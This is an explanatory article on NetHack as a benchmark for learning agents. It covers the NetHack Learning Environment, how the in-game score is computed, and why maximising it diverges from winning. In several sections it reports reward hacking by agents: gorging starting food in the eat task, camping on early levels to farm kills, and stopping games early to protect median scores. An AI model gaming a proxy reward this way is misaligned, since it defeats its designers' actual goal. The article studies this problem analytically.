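# NetHack: when the game score and the real goal come apart

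## NetHack, its goal, and the environment in which agents learn it

NetHack is a single-player computer game, first released in 1987, in which a hero explores a dungeon full of monsters and traps. The player wins by *ascending*, which means fetching the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of the dungeon and offering it to the hero's god on the last level. The game also keeps a running score, which rises when the hero kills monsters, collects gold or gets deeper into the dungeon. Since 2020, AI researchers have used NetHack to test programs that learn to act. These programs have almost never come near ascension, so researchers have mostly trained and ranked them on the score. A hero can earn a high score without getting closer to winning, and NetHack has become a well-documented example of the gap between what a learning system is rewarded for and what its designers want.

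### The game

NetHack draws its world in letters and punctuation marks. The hero is an `@`, a dog is a `d`, and `>` marks a staircase down. A line at the top of the screen shows messages about what has just happened ("You hear someone counting money"), and two lines at the bottom give the hero's condition. A blog post, *Play NetHack* (2008), reproduces a screen whose last line begins:

`Dlvl:6 $:1329 HP:48(48)`

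This hero is on dungeon level 6 (a higher number means deeper), carries 1,329 pieces of gold, and has all 48 hit points. The rest of the line shows 17 points of magical energy, an armour class of 7, an experience level of 5, and 3,717 turns played. The dungeon level is the hero's location, while the experience level measures the hero's strength and rises mainly through killing monsters. A weak hero can be on a deep level, though usually not for long.

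Before the first turn, the player picks a hero or lets the program pick one. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, count thirteen roles (valkyrie, wizard and tourist among them), five races, three moral alignments and two genders. The choice affects the hero's starting items and which monsters are hostile. Death is permanent, and the player begins again at the top with a new hero. The program generates new levels for every game, so nobody can memorise a route. Certain landmarks always exist, but their exact positions change. For example, the Oracle is a character who is always somewhere between dungeon levels 5 and 9.

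The hero can die of hunger as well as from monsters, so they must keep finding food, and much of what lies around is rotten or poisonous. The map shows only what the hero has seen, and finding secret doors takes patient searching. Deeper in the dungeon, survival depends on obscure knowledge. To get past Medusa, for example, the hero must cross water where a kraken may drown them, then face her gaze, which kills at once unless they have covered their eyes with a towel or hold up a mirror.

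To ascend, the hero must go down through more than 50 levels to get the Amulet, climb all the way back up, and then cross five final levels: the four Elemental Planes and the Astral Plane, where the hero offers the Amulet.

Few games end in ascension. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) puts the share at about 0.96%, based on January 2024 statistics from alt.org, a public server where anyone can play. The figure counts games, not players, so it mixes first-time visitors with experts. Most players lack the necessary knowledge and care, which take years to acquire. Bad luck does not explain the low rate, since the same server had recorded a streak of 61 human ascensions by October 2020.

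Küttler and colleagues say that expert players win NetHack in tens of thousands of turns, and that the average win can take hundreds of thousands. NetHackWiki's *Speed ascension* gives lower numbers, with 50,000 to 100,000 turns for most first wins and under 50,000 for a careful player who has read up on the game. On either estimate, one mistake late in the game can undo days of play.

### The NetHack Learning Environment

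The NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) is free software that Küttler, then at Facebook AI Research, and his co-authors released in June 2020. It connects a learning program to NetHack 3.6.6, then the newest version. An earlier interface for learning agents had removed boulders, traps and locked doors to make the game easier. The NLE leaves the rules unchanged and adds only control over the random numbers and access to the game's internal state. The version matters because older bots had grown strong through exploits that the NetHack developers had since removed, such as "pudding farming", endlessly spawning and killing one kind of monster for experience and items. The game has also changed since the version the NLE uses, and *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026) mentions more than 3,100 fixes and changes.

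At every step the agent receives a map of 21 by 79 squares, each showing one of 5,991 possible symbols. It also receives the current game message, the contents of the hero's pack, and a list of numbers much like the status lines above. It then chooses one action. The main text of the 2020 paper lists 93 actions, of which 16 are for movement (eight directions, each as one step or a run) and 77 are commands such as eating, kicking, reading and praying. Its appendix lists 98, and a later competition version of the environment has 121. The game runs at about 14,400 steps a second on an ordinary laptop, fast enough for an agent to practice for a billion steps.

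Agents have access to the whole game but cannot always use it. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that many agents cannot see the menus NetHack opens when the hero picks something from a pile or takes an item out of a bag. Such an agent may open a menu without detecting it and keep pressing movement keys. The post attributes much of the slow progress to the interface. However, its combined fixes for these faults brought only a modest gain in the full game, so the interface is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

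The NLE comes with seven ready-made tasks, each with its own reward:

| Task | What earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Staircase | 100 for reaching the stairs down, within 1,000 steps |
| Pet | 100 for reaching the stairs down with the hero's pet alongside |
| Eat | Every increase in the hero's nutrition |
| Gold | Every piece of gold the hero picks up |
| Scout | 1 for every map square the hero sees for the first time |
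| Score | Every increase in the in-game score |
| Oracle | 1,000, in the 2020 paper, for reaching the Oracle |

Meta AI's 2020 release announcement, *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning*, calls these "only proxy tasks" for measuring what current agents can do. The real aim is the full game, for which the designers set a much harder test. They would consider the NLE solved once agents can ascend ten times in a row, without a retry, in games they have never seen and with a random role, race, alignment and gender each time. Agents may not save the game and reload it after a mistake. Küttler and colleagues thought this was out of reach for machine learning in the foreseeable future, and recommended that researchers compare agents on the score task in the meantime.

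A computer agent has since won at least once. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra ascended on 21 September 2026 as a dwarven valkyrie, after 37,140 turns and on its third attempt. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) announced an ascension at the software-testing company Antithesis that November. Kenny claims a first only "to my knowledge", but the game ran on a public server and anyone can inspect its record. One win is still far short of ten in a row with random heroes.

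Results under standard test conditions are much weaker. BALROG, a set of games for testing language models, rates a NetHack game from 0 to 100% by how far the hero got. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 20.61% as the best game on BALROG's public leaderboard, also played by GPT-6 Astra. The leaderboard agent sees only the last 16 observations and has no tools, whereas the Astra that won had written its own software for playing and kept its memory in files. Other models remain near the top of the dungeon. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games when it had a library of 78 ready-made skills, such as exploring or fighting, but in only 3% when it played with single keystrokes.

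### Learning from reward

The NLE's own baseline agents learn by *reinforcement learning*. Each agent has a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes. After every action, the environment returns a number called the *reward*, which is often zero. Over many games, the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions more probable if they led to more reward than expected and less probable if they led to less.

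Most training procedures count later reward for less than immediate reward. They add up

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number slightly below 1. G is the *return*, and the policy changes so as to make it larger. In some of their experiments Küttler and colleagues set γ to 0.999 for the task's own reward. At that setting a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, and one 10,000 steps away keeps about one part in 22,000. At 50,000 steps, a plausible length for a win, practically nothing is left.

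Suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 for ascension and 0 for everything else. This reward matches the goal of NetHack exactly, because ascending is how a player wins. A new policy presses keys more or less at random, and its hero dies near the top of the dungeon with a return of 0. A slightly better policy gets its hero to dungeon level 10 and also earns 0. Training works by comparing returns, so it can't favor the better policy when both returns are the same. Researchers call a reward like this *sparse*. Küttler and colleagues closed their paper with a tribute to the 863,918,816 simulated heroes who died during the project, all of whom would have earned a return of 0 under this reward.

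Even a lucky win would be hard to learn from, because the agent would have to work out which of its tens of thousands of actions had mattered. This problem is called *credit assignment*, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies it as a particular challenge of NetHack.

The baseline experiments show the effect well short of ascension. Küttler and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps on each task, with four kinds of hero. The staircase is close enough that a beginner sometimes stumbles on it, and the agents learned to reach it in 50% (tourist) to 80% (wizard) of games. The Oracle is about five to nine levels down, and no agent found it except one lucky valkyrie. Heroes in the Oracle task hardly left the first floor, reaching dungeon level 1.1 on average. The same kind of agent, playing a monk, averaged level 5.4 when its reward was the score. The score reward, though not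 designed for finding the Oracle, therefore brought heroes much nearer to it than the Oracle reward did.

One alternative to a substitute goal is to reward the agent for curiosity. Küttler and colleagues tested this with random network distillation, which adds a bonus whenever the agent meets something unfamiliar. The bonus helped on several tasks, but it did not get agents to the Oracle, and agents trained on the bonus alone made no real progress through the dungeon. They suspect that novelty is a poor guide in a game where something new turns up constantly. Another method, Go-Explore, had done very well on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an older video game known for its sparse reward. It memorises sequences of actions that lead back to promising places and explores onward from there. That works when the game is identical every time, but NetHack builds a new dungeon for each hero.

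How sparse a reward is depends on the player as well as the game. An agent that already won one game in three could presumably learn something from a reward for ascension alone, but agents that start from scratch cannot, and neither can the smaller language models. When Cupiał and colleagues trained two of these smaller models in 2026, they still used the change in the in-game score as the reward, although they note that the score is not always aligned with winning.

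A *proxy* is a quantity that someone measures or rewards in place of the thing they care about. NetHack researchers use the in-game score as a proxy, both to reward agents during training and to evaluate them afterwards. It is useful because it changes early and often, and because a hero who gets deeper and kills more monsters has usually played better than one who did not. Küttler and colleagues called it a sensible proxy for incremental progress, but they doubted that maximising it would be enough to win and pointed out that expert humans can ascend while keeping their score as low as possible.

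*Reward hacking* means collecting reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In the eat task, for example, the agent is rewarded for any increase in nutrition, which is meant to teach it to keep its hero fed over a long game. Monks and tourists start with food in their packs, so an agent can collect reward at once by having the hero eat all of it in the first few turns. This satisfies the task's rule, but the hero risks choking to death and has nothing left for later. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the term for a stranger case from the Oracle task, in which an agent got the reward although the game's real Oracle was somewhere else.

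## How the score is computed, and where it departs from winning

Arch Linux's copy of the NetHack manual page distinguishes winning from "merely playing to beat other people's high scores". It gives the score as roughly the gold the hero has found plus four times their experience points, which determine their experience level. The full calculation has more terms, most of which have nothing to do with the Amulet.

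### The running score

NetHack updates the score throughout the game and can display it at the bottom of the screen. The source code of an older version, 3.3, which DragonFly BSD hosts, computes this running score as

score = gold gained + experience score + 50 × (D − 1) + deep bonus

The gold gained is what the hero holds now, including gold in containers, minus what they started with, or zero if that is negative. D is the deepest dungeon level the hero has reached. The deep bonus is zero down to level 20, then 1,000 for each level past 20, up to 10,000 at level 30.

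The experience score comes mostly from killing monsters. In the code reproduced on NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/exper.c*, whenever the hero gains experience points, the score rises by four times that number, plus an extra amount for certain events. This table shows the main events from NetHackWiki's page about the score, together with gold and depth.

| What the hero does | Points |
|---|---|
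| Gains a piece of gold | 1 |
| Kills a monster | 4 × the monster's experience points |
| Identifies a potion by drinking it, a scroll by reading it, or a wand by zapping it or engraving with it | 10 |
| Reads a novel for the first time | 80 |
| Gets a major consultation from the Oracle, with no minor one before it | 210 + 21 × the hero's experience level |
| Reaches a new deepest level, from 2 to 20 | 50 |
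| Reaches a new deepest level, from 21 to 30 | 1,050 |
| Reaches a new deepest level, 31 or below | 50 |

A separate list, *Calculation of player's score in NetHack 3.4*, has the same coefficients. Both lists place gold and depth among the points that the game awards at the end, but the source code already includes them in the running score. The code matters more here because the NLE passes the bottom-line figures, including the score, to the agent.

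Gold can add more points than depth. The hero on the sample screen in the last section was on dungeon level 6 with 1,329 pieces of gold. If they had started with no gold and had never been deeper, they had 1,329 points for gold and 250 for depth. A hero who pays a shopkeeper 300 pieces for armour immediately loses 300 points, even though the armour may help them live longer.

Killing a strong monster earns far more points than killing a weak one. A monster's level measures its strength, and the code adds 50 experience points for killing any monster above level 8, so each of these kills earns at least 200 points. These monsters include fire giants and mind flayers, and a new hero who meets one will probably die.

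Because D is the deepest level reached so far, the hero earns no depth points on the way back up. Picking up the Amulet adds no points either. In the second half of a winning game, the hero carries the Amulet to the surface and through the last five levels, and the running score rises only through what they kill, collect or identify along the way.

### The final score

When the game ends, NetHack adjusts the running score. If the hero has died, it takes away a tenth of the gold gained. Death carries no other penalty, so a hero who has gained no gold loses only the chance to earn more points.

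In the versions that NetHackWiki covers, the game doubles the score of a hero who ascends having kept their starting moral alignment throughout. It multiplies the score by 1.5 if the hero converted permanently and then switched back with a magic helmet. In version 3.6, a hero who ascends under a different alignment gets no multiplier. The game then adds points for valuables in the pack of a hero who ascended or left the dungeon alive, such as 4,000 for a diamond or 25,000 for the Book of the Dead, one of the items a player needs to reach the Amulet. It also adds the hit points of any pets standing next to the hero.

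All of this happens after play ends. Only the doubling depends on winning, and the running score does not include it.

### From score to reward

The score task turns the running score into a reward by taking the difference between one step and the next. If Sₜ is the score after step t, the reward for that step is

rₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁ − p

Here p is a small penalty that Küttler and colleagues apply in all their tasks. It is 0.001 if the agent's action does not advance the game's clock, as when the hero walks into a wall or the agent moves through a menu, and 0 otherwise. In MiniHack, a related package for building smaller NetHack tasks, the default penalty is 0.01 (*Reward Function*).

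The penalty only slightly discourages useless keystrokes. A thousand of them subtract one point, and killing the weakest kind of monster earns enough to offset four thousand. Waiting advances the clock, so the agent loses no points when its hero stands still.

Over a whole game the differences cancel. The score starts at zero, and the sum

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_T − S_T₋₁)

leaves only S_T, the running score at the last step T. Apart from the penalty and the discount factor, then, an agent that maximises its total reward is maximising the running score at the moment the game stops. How the game stops makes no difference to the sum. An agent that offers the Amulet on the Astral Plane gets no reward for that action, and an agent whose hero dies loses only the points it might still have earned.

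### Two heroes

Consider two heroes who pick up no gold and identify no items. The first takes every staircase down, fights nothing and dies on dungeon level 5. They have reached four new levels, which gives

50 × (5 − 1) = 200 points.

The second hero stays on levels 1 and 2 and kills 50 weak monsters worth one experience point each. This hero scores 4 × 50 = 200 points for the kills and 50 for reaching level 2, for a total of 250.

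Players call the first approach *diving*, and the second is a form of *camping*. Both heroes have gained points, the camper more than the diver. The Amulet is in Moloch's Sanctum, the lowest level of the main dungeon, which is between 45 and 53 levels down depending on the game. The diver died at least 40 levels above it, while the camper is alive but at least 43 levels above it and has no reason to descend.

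The camper's 50 experience points are progress of a kind if the hero then goes deeper, since they make the hero somewhat stronger and a careful player might well train first. But they add the same amount to the score whether or not the hero goes deeper, and the score gives only a weak incentive to leave. Reaching level 3 is worth 50 points, about as much as killing 13 more weak monsters, and is more dangerous.

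The discount factor can change whether diving or camping earns the higher return. Suppose the diver reaches a new level every 100 steps, while the camper reaches level 2 at step 100 and kills one monster every 40 steps. With γ at 0.999, the diver's return is about 157 and the camper's about 130, because most of the camper's points come late. Training with this discount would favour diving, whereas training without one would favour camping, so the strategy an agent learns depends on a setting that has nothing to do with winning NetHack.

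### The scores of human winners

Players who win usually have very high scores. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports an average of 6.98 million points across a sample of 20,000 winning human games from alt.org. Küttler et al. had already noted that scores for ascension (winning the game) on the same server ranged from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions, so players who have all won can differ a hundredfold in score.

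Depth accounts for less than 0.4% of the 6.98 million average. Even in a game with the deepest possible Sanctum, the two depth terms come to 12,600 points, or 25,200 after doubling. All the artifacts (unique magical items) on NetHackWiki's list would together add about 287,000, or 4%. Most of the average must come from kills, gold and gems, which winners accumulate over a long game. A player called Berry used a bug that duplicates gold and ascended with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the largest number the program could store.

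At the other end, an ascension in version 3.6 can score as little as 12,200. This minimum applies when the Sanctum is on level 45, and the coefficients above reproduce it exactly:

50 × (45 − 1) + 10,000 = 12,200

A winning hero earns points for reaching the bottom but none for fetching the Amulet, bringing it up and offering it. Another hero who reached level 45 and died there would have the same score. A hero who died on level 30 would have 11,450 points, and killing 188 of the weakest monsters would put them ahead of the winner.

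To finish with the minimum score, a player has to avoid nearly everything that normally earns points. NetHackWiki recommends playing as a pacifist, with a gnomish healer or an elven wizard. Players can't gain strength by fighting, so they begin with a potion of gain level, which they must identify without drinking it. They also can't consult the Oracle. They identify scrolls and potions from shop prices or by watching monsters use them, since testing an unknown item could earn 10 points. Before the offering, they change their alignment to avoid the doubling, drop their gold and valuables, and make sure no pet is next to them.

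A few players have won with very low scores. One called Yeti ascended in a 2014 tournament with 24,400 points, the minimum in version 3.4.3, which always doubled the points of a player who ascended. Players generally consider a low-scoring ascension more prestigious than a high-scoring one.

These games show that a high score is unnecessary for winning, but they are weaker evidence against using the score in training than they may seem. The players could already win and were deliberately making the game harder. An agent that learned to ascend would most likely score highly, as ordinary human winners do. The example of the two heroes near the top of the dungeon is a more serious problem, because agents begin there.

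### What a correlation among winners can show

Hambro and his co-authors acknowledged that the score does not correspond directly to progress towards ascension, but argued that high scores generally go with good play. As evidence, they noted that a winner needs only 12,200 points but typically has 6.98 million. In the competition they organised, they ranked entries by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. No entry ascended, so the median score decided the ranking.

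The human figures suggest that someone who finishes a game with several million points, without exploiting a bug, has almost certainly played well, because a poor player's hero dies long before collecting that much. But the sample contains only winners, so it shows the usual score of a won game. Estimating the chance of winning given a certain score would also require the games that people lost.

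The first NLE agents averaged between 11 points (tourist) and 748 (monk) on the score task. In this range, we also can't tell from a sample of winning games whether an agent that improves from 300 to 700 points has become more likely to win. The extra 400 points might come from eight more dungeon levels, 100 weak monsters or one pile of gold.

Score and winning go together in human games because the same skill produces both. Most human winners were trying to win, and surviving more than 50 levels required them to kill strong monsters, which earned points, as did the treasure they found while exploring. An agent in training is trying only to raise the score. If it finds a way to earn points without this skill, training will strengthen that behaviour, and the agent's score will no longer rise with its progress towards winning.

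*AI Finds A Way* illustrates the general problem with an imaginary cleaning robot that has learned to minimise visible clutter. In most homes, having little visible clutter is a fair sign of tidiness, but the robot can reduce visible clutter by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. A survey of tidy homes would not have revealed this problem, because the people living in them were not trying to hide clutter.

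### The case for the score in 2020

Küttler and his co-authors were aware of several of these objections when they recommended the score task. They considered it the best candidate among their seven tasks because the score rises as the hero reaches greater depths, kills enemies, collects gold and learns about potions, scrolls and wands, all of which a good player does. They asked researchers to report the average score over 1,000 games in dungeons the agent had never seen, and to state which hero it played, which actions it could take and which behaviours its designers had written by hand.

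The score weights these things unevenly. The hero earns 10 points for each item identified, but only by trying it out, which is the risky way to identify it. A player who deduces from a potion's price that it is dangerous gets no points. Depth counts for more, but for less than half of a typical early score. The monk agents reached level 5.4 on average, which was worth 220 of their 748 points, and most of the rest must have come from fighting and gold. Monks in the scout task went just as deep, to level 5.5 on average, but scored lower.

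The recommendation concerned how to compare agents, so it is compatible with the doubt Küttler and colleagues expressed about what training agents to maximise the score could achieve.

Later evidence gives some support for using the score to make comparisons. Cupiał and colleagues had 14 language models play without any training on the game's score, using single keystrokes, ready-made skills or a mixture of the two. The average scores were 84 with keystrokes, 291 with the mixture and 318 with skills. The average deepest levels were 1.19, 2.79 and 2.88, so score and depth ranked the three ways of playing in the same order. However, the gaps were wider in score than in depth. On average, models with skills scored nearly four times as many points as models with keystrokes but reached less than two levels deeper.

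## How agents raise the score without getting closer to winning

The running score does not depend on how the game ends, so an agent can collect points by diving, camping, or both. In 2020, the first NLE agents dived. In a public competition the following year, several entries camped on the first dungeon level, and the winning program camped there before diving.

### Diving in the 2020 baselines

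Küttler and colleagues gave their baseline agents a small set of actions, mainly moving, searching, kicking and eating, and trained a separate agent for each reward and each hero. This table shows how the monk did under four of the rewards, averaged over the last 1,000 games.

| Reward | Score | Dungeon level | Experience level | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 748 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 932 |
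| Scout | 372 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 838 |
| Gold | 307 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 947 |
| Eat | 36 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1,254 |

The monk trained on the score spent about 170 steps on each dungeon level and was still a weak hero, at experience level 3, when the game ended. A few games went much better. The monk's deepest run reached dungeon level 11, where a forest centaur killed the hero at experience level 7 with 4,260 points. One valkyrie reached dungeon level 12 and had 2,176 points when a gnome lord killed her.

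Depth accounted for only a small part of these totals. Reaching level 11 is worth 500 points, about 12% of that monk's score. The tourists came closer to pure diving. One had 200 points when a hobgoblin killed it on level 5, the same total as the hypothetical diver in the last section.

Descending raises the score partly because each new level earns 50 points, but the results for the other rewards suggest that agents would descend without this bonus. The monk trained on the gold reward, which gives nothing for depth, still reached level 4.2 on average because each new level has more gold. New levels also have unseen map squares, which add to the scout reward, and more monsters to kill, which adds to the score. Agents trained to eat stayed near the top of the dungeon, since a monk can eat its starting food anywhere.

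The most useful comparison is with the scout agents, which went as deep as the score agents with half the points. (The average of 5.5 levels for scouting monks comes from a version with an added curiosity bonus, and the plain version in the table reached 5.3.) Apart from about 220 points each for depth, the score agent earned roughly 530 points from fighting, gold and other sources, and the scout agent about 160. The extra fighting raised the hero by one experience level but did not get it any deeper.

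Küttler and colleagues consider the scout agents' behaviour sensible. A hero who avoids fights is less likely to die early. The hero also gains experience levels more slowly, which keeps new monsters weaker because NetHack bases their difficulty partly on the hero's experience level. Some human players hold back their experience level for the same reason. So the lower score does not show that the scout agents played worse. Both kinds of agent reached about level 5, and we can't tell from the figures which was closer to winning.

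The training procedure may also have favoured diving. Küttler and colleagues did not feed the score increases to the agent as they were, but first compressed each reward r to

tanh(r / 100)

This function keeps small rewards almost proportional to the points earned and never exceeds 1. Killing the weakest kind of monster (4 points) becomes 0.04, reaching a new level (50 points) becomes 0.46, and killing a strong monster (200 points) becomes 0.96. The strong monster is worth four new levels in game points, but it was worth only about two in training. Training therefore rewarded agents less for killing dangerous monsters, relative to taking the next staircase, than the game's score does.

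An agent can fail to learn even the proxy it is trained on. The tourist agents trained on the score mostly stayed on the first floor and collected almost nothing, averaging 11 points and dungeon level 1.1 over 795 steps. They neither dived nor camped. Tourists trained on the scout reward reached level 2.7 and scored 105 points, nearly ten times as many.

### Why camping pays

The hero earns the 50 points for reaching a new level only once, but monsters keep appearing on every level throughout the game. A hero who can beat the monsters on level 1 can stay there and keep earning points with no fixed limit. Staying also avoids the stronger monsters below, and each kill adds experience that makes the next fight safer.

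The winner of the 2021 competition had a median score of 5,300 points. A hero who earned points only for depth would have to reach dungeon level 25 to match that, since level 24 gives 5,150. A hero who stayed on level 1 could match it with 1,325 experience points. Moving to level 2 would then add less than 1% to that hero's score.

The main limit on camping is hunger, since a hero who never explores will run short of food that is safe to eat.

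ICLR Blogposts argues that an agent that maximised the score perfectly would never finish the game, because monsters appear endlessly. A discount factor makes the total return finite but does not remove the problem. Offering the Amulet adds nothing to the running score and ends the game, so a perfect score maximiser would always do better to keep killing monsters. This argument assumes an ideal agent, which could presumably reach the Astral Plane if it had a reason to. Real agents camp because they would die if they went down.

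### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Challenge was a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers, Hambro and colleagues, asked teams to win NetHack with either a trained agent or a symbolic bot, which follows rules written by hand. The competition ran for 144 days and drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions. A $20,000 prize fund covered four tracks: best agent overall, best agent that made substantial use of a neural network, best agent without one, and best agent from an academic or independent team.

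During development, the organisers tested each submission on 512 games. The top 15 entries in each track could enter the final phase, where the organisers tested up to three submissions per team on 4,096 games each. The environment picked a new role, race, alignment and gender for every game. This made the task much harder than the 2020 score task, where each agent trained and played with a single kind of hero.

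No agent ascended, so the ranking depended on the median score. AutoAscend, a symbolic bot, won with a median of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, and symbolic bots took the top three places overall. The best neural entry improved on the 2020 baseline almost fivefold.

Hambro and colleagues nevertheless considered a score of 5,300 only slightly better than a beginner's. AutoAscend did far better with strong heroes. One in 20 of its valkyries scored over 30,000, and one in 20 reached dungeon level 10 or experience level 10, though usually not in the same game. Even those heroes were about 40 dungeon levels above the Amulet.

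### How a median over random roles favours caution

The median is the middle score when the games are ranked, so it doesn't depend on how far the better games rise above it. Suppose an entry plays one game with each of NetHack's 13 roles. Six strong heroes score 9,000 points each and seven weak ones score 1,000 each, so the median, the seventh score, is 1,000. If the team triples every strong hero's score to 27,000, the mean rises from about 4,700 to 13,000, but the median is still 1,000. If the team instead raises one weak hero's score to 3,000, the median becomes 3,000.

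In the Challenge, barbarians, monks, samurai and valkyries tended to do well, while healers, rogues, tourists and wizards did badly. To improve its rank, a team had to work on the weak heroes. Hambro and colleagues saw some entries keep these heroes on the top levels, which protected them from dangerous monsters.

The median also discourages gambling with any one hero. A wizard who goes down early might score 20,000 in one game out of five and die with 500 points in the others, for a mean of 4,400 and a median of 500. A wizard who camps on the first floor and reliably scores 2,000 has less than half the mean but four times the median. A player who wanted to win would have to take the gamble at some point, because the game can't be won from the first floor.

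The official rules put the real goal first, since an ascension would have outranked any median score. But this rule didn't influence a team that didn't expect any agent it could build to ascend.

The time limit also encouraged early stopping. An entry had two hours for its 512 development games and about a day for the final 4,096, so some programs saved time by ending a game once the hero had passed a certain score. Extra points in an already good game do not change the median score, so stopping early does not hurt an entry's rank unless it ties with another. But it ends any chance the hero had of getting further. The organisers found signs of early stopping in the second-placed symbolic bot and in the best neural entry.

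### The leading entries

Maciej and Michał Sypetkowski wrote AutoAscend as a collection of *strategies*, with no neural network. Each strategy is a routine for one kind of behaviour, and rules determine when one interrupts another. The bot switches from exploring to combat when it detects a monster, and from combat to emergency healing when the hero is badly hurt. In combat it chooses among 34 possible actions (moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in each of eight directions, plus waiting and writing a protective word on the floor). It rates each action with a hand-written formula and takes the one with the highest rating.

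The bot also uses expert knowledge. It deduces what an item is from its price in a shop, solves the boulder puzzles in a side branch called Sokoban, and dips long swords into fountains to try to get the magical sword Excalibur. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the hero camps on the first dungeon level until experience level 8 and then goes down quickly. Training a weak hero before the descent makes sense for a player who wants to win, so this camping is not necessarily a way of gaming the score. But many of AutoAscend's heroes get little further. In a later set of test games, it averaged 8,556 points and dungeon level 3.1, and at that level depth accounts for just over 1% of the score.

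AutoAscend's average depth is more than two levels shallower than the 2020 monk's, but its score is over eleven times as high. AutoAscend is clearly the stronger player despite ranking lower on depth, since it survives for around 20,000 turns with random heroes, while the monk lasted fewer than 1,000 steps.

RAPH, the winner of the neural track, combines hand-written rules with a neural network. The rules decide whether the hero should eat, explore, manage items or fight. The network takes over only when a monster comes near, and it chooses from 19 actions: eight directions for moving or striking, eight for shooting, and one each for waiting, praying and writing the protective word. The team trained the network on stretches of play with a hostile monster in view, because fighting accounts for most of the score. RAPH appears to have kept its heroes on the first dungeon level, apart from accidents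 such as falling through a hole.

KakaoBrain came second in the neural track with agents that learned from scratch. The team trained one general agent and five specialists, for healers, rangers, rogues, tourists and wizards, each for 10 billion steps. The specialists received extra rewards: healers for regaining health, rangers for killing with fired missiles, rogues and tourists for killing with thrown objects, and wizards for killing with spells. The team added these rewards as proxies for playing each role well, because playing well raises the score, which is itself a proxy for winning.

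The team Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, whose name is unrelated to OpenAI's later model, came third in the neural track. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) describes the team's agent as the best in the Challenge that relied entirely on learning. A baseline the team released during the competition reached a mean score of about 700 after less than a day of training on one graphics card, but it did not learn the more complex play that tourists, healers and wizards need. The team's final entry also appears to have stayed on the first level.

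### Hunger and "quit"

NetHack records how every game ends. Hambro and colleagues tabulated the most common endings for the finalists, from up to 12,288 games each.

| Entry | Ended as "quit" | Died of starvation |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | 34% | 5% |
| Second symbolic bot | 44% | 5% |
| Third symbolic bot | 16% | 7% |
| RAPH | 46% | 4% |
| KakaoBrain | 11% | 3% |
| Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 | 5% or less | 6% |

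Only the two entries with the highest "quit" figures showed signs of stopping games early. Hambro and colleagues don't explain AutoAscend's figure of 34%.

Hunger killed more heroes than the starvation column shows, because a starving hero faints, and if a monster then kills the hero, the game records the monster as the cause of death. In 32% of AutoAscend's games, the hero had fainted from hunger when the game ended, compared with 18% for the second symbolic bot and 29% for the third. The organisers think that keeping heroes on the top levels probably contributed, because a hero who does not explore soon runs out of food.

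AutoAscend's high fainting rate has at least one other likely cause, which is that the bot prays for help only when the hero is already fainting. Before that, it eats fresh corpses when it can, then the rations in its pack. Its heroes fainted in 93% of games, compared with 29% for RAPH, which stayed on the first level throughout. Fainting is therefore a poor indicator of how much an entry camped, because it also depends on how long the program waits to pray.

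The monsters that killed the heroes give some indication of where they died. Jackals and sewer rats, among the weakest monsters in the game, were prominent killers in the results for RAPH and Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5. The fourth-placed neural entry lost its heroes mainly to dwarves and gnome lords. Küttler and colleagues had seen gnome lords become a more common cause of death as their agents went deeper, so this entry probably descended further than the others. Only 42 of its heroes starved, but that may be because the rest died before they got hungry, rather than because they fed themselves better.

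### Did the agents learn to camp?

*AI Finds A Way* retells the Challenge as a case of reward hacking, in which many high-scoring agents "learned" to camp on the early levels and kill monsters. The organisers instead describe an "intentional restriction" to the top levels, and say it was the teams that emphasised score over progress.

Neither AutoAscend nor RAPH learned to stay on the first level, which affects what we can conclude from the Challenge. People wrote all of AutoAscend's rules, including the one that keeps the hero there. RAPH learned only how to fight. Its network had no action for taking a staircase, so the decision to stay on the first level must have come from the hand-written part.

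The team Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 fits the retelling best, since its agent learned by trial and error and stayed on the first level. Hambro and colleagues do not say whether the agent learned to stay there on its own or the team made it stay, for instance by removing the command for going down, and we can't tell from the competition results.

The Challenge is still an example of Goodhart's law, which *AI Finds A Way* cites and which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But the teams did most of the optimising. *AI Finds A Way* points out that an agent in training doesn't know that camping is undesirable, but the teams did, since they had entered a contest to win NetHack, and they camped because it improved their rank.

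Experiments by Piterbarg and colleagues provide better evidence about learning. They had AutoAscend play more than 100,000 games and recorded what it did at each of about 3 billion steps. They then trained neural networks to predict the bot's next keystroke from the screen, a method called *behavioural cloning*, which uses no reward. In further runs, they combined imitation with reinforcement learning on the score.

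The table compares two kinds of network. The plain one predicts the keystroke directly, while the hierarchical one first predicts which of AutoAscend's strategies is in use. Scores are averages over six training runs, and the other figures come from the best run for each network.

| Agent | Training | Mean score | Mean dungeon level | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Imitation | 658 | 1.11 | 5,351 |
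| Plain network | Imitation and score | 1,204 | 1.07 | 8,712 |
| Hierarchical network | Imitation | 931 | 1.09 | 6,983 |
| Hierarchical network | Imitation and score | 1,551 | 1.09 | 11,435 |
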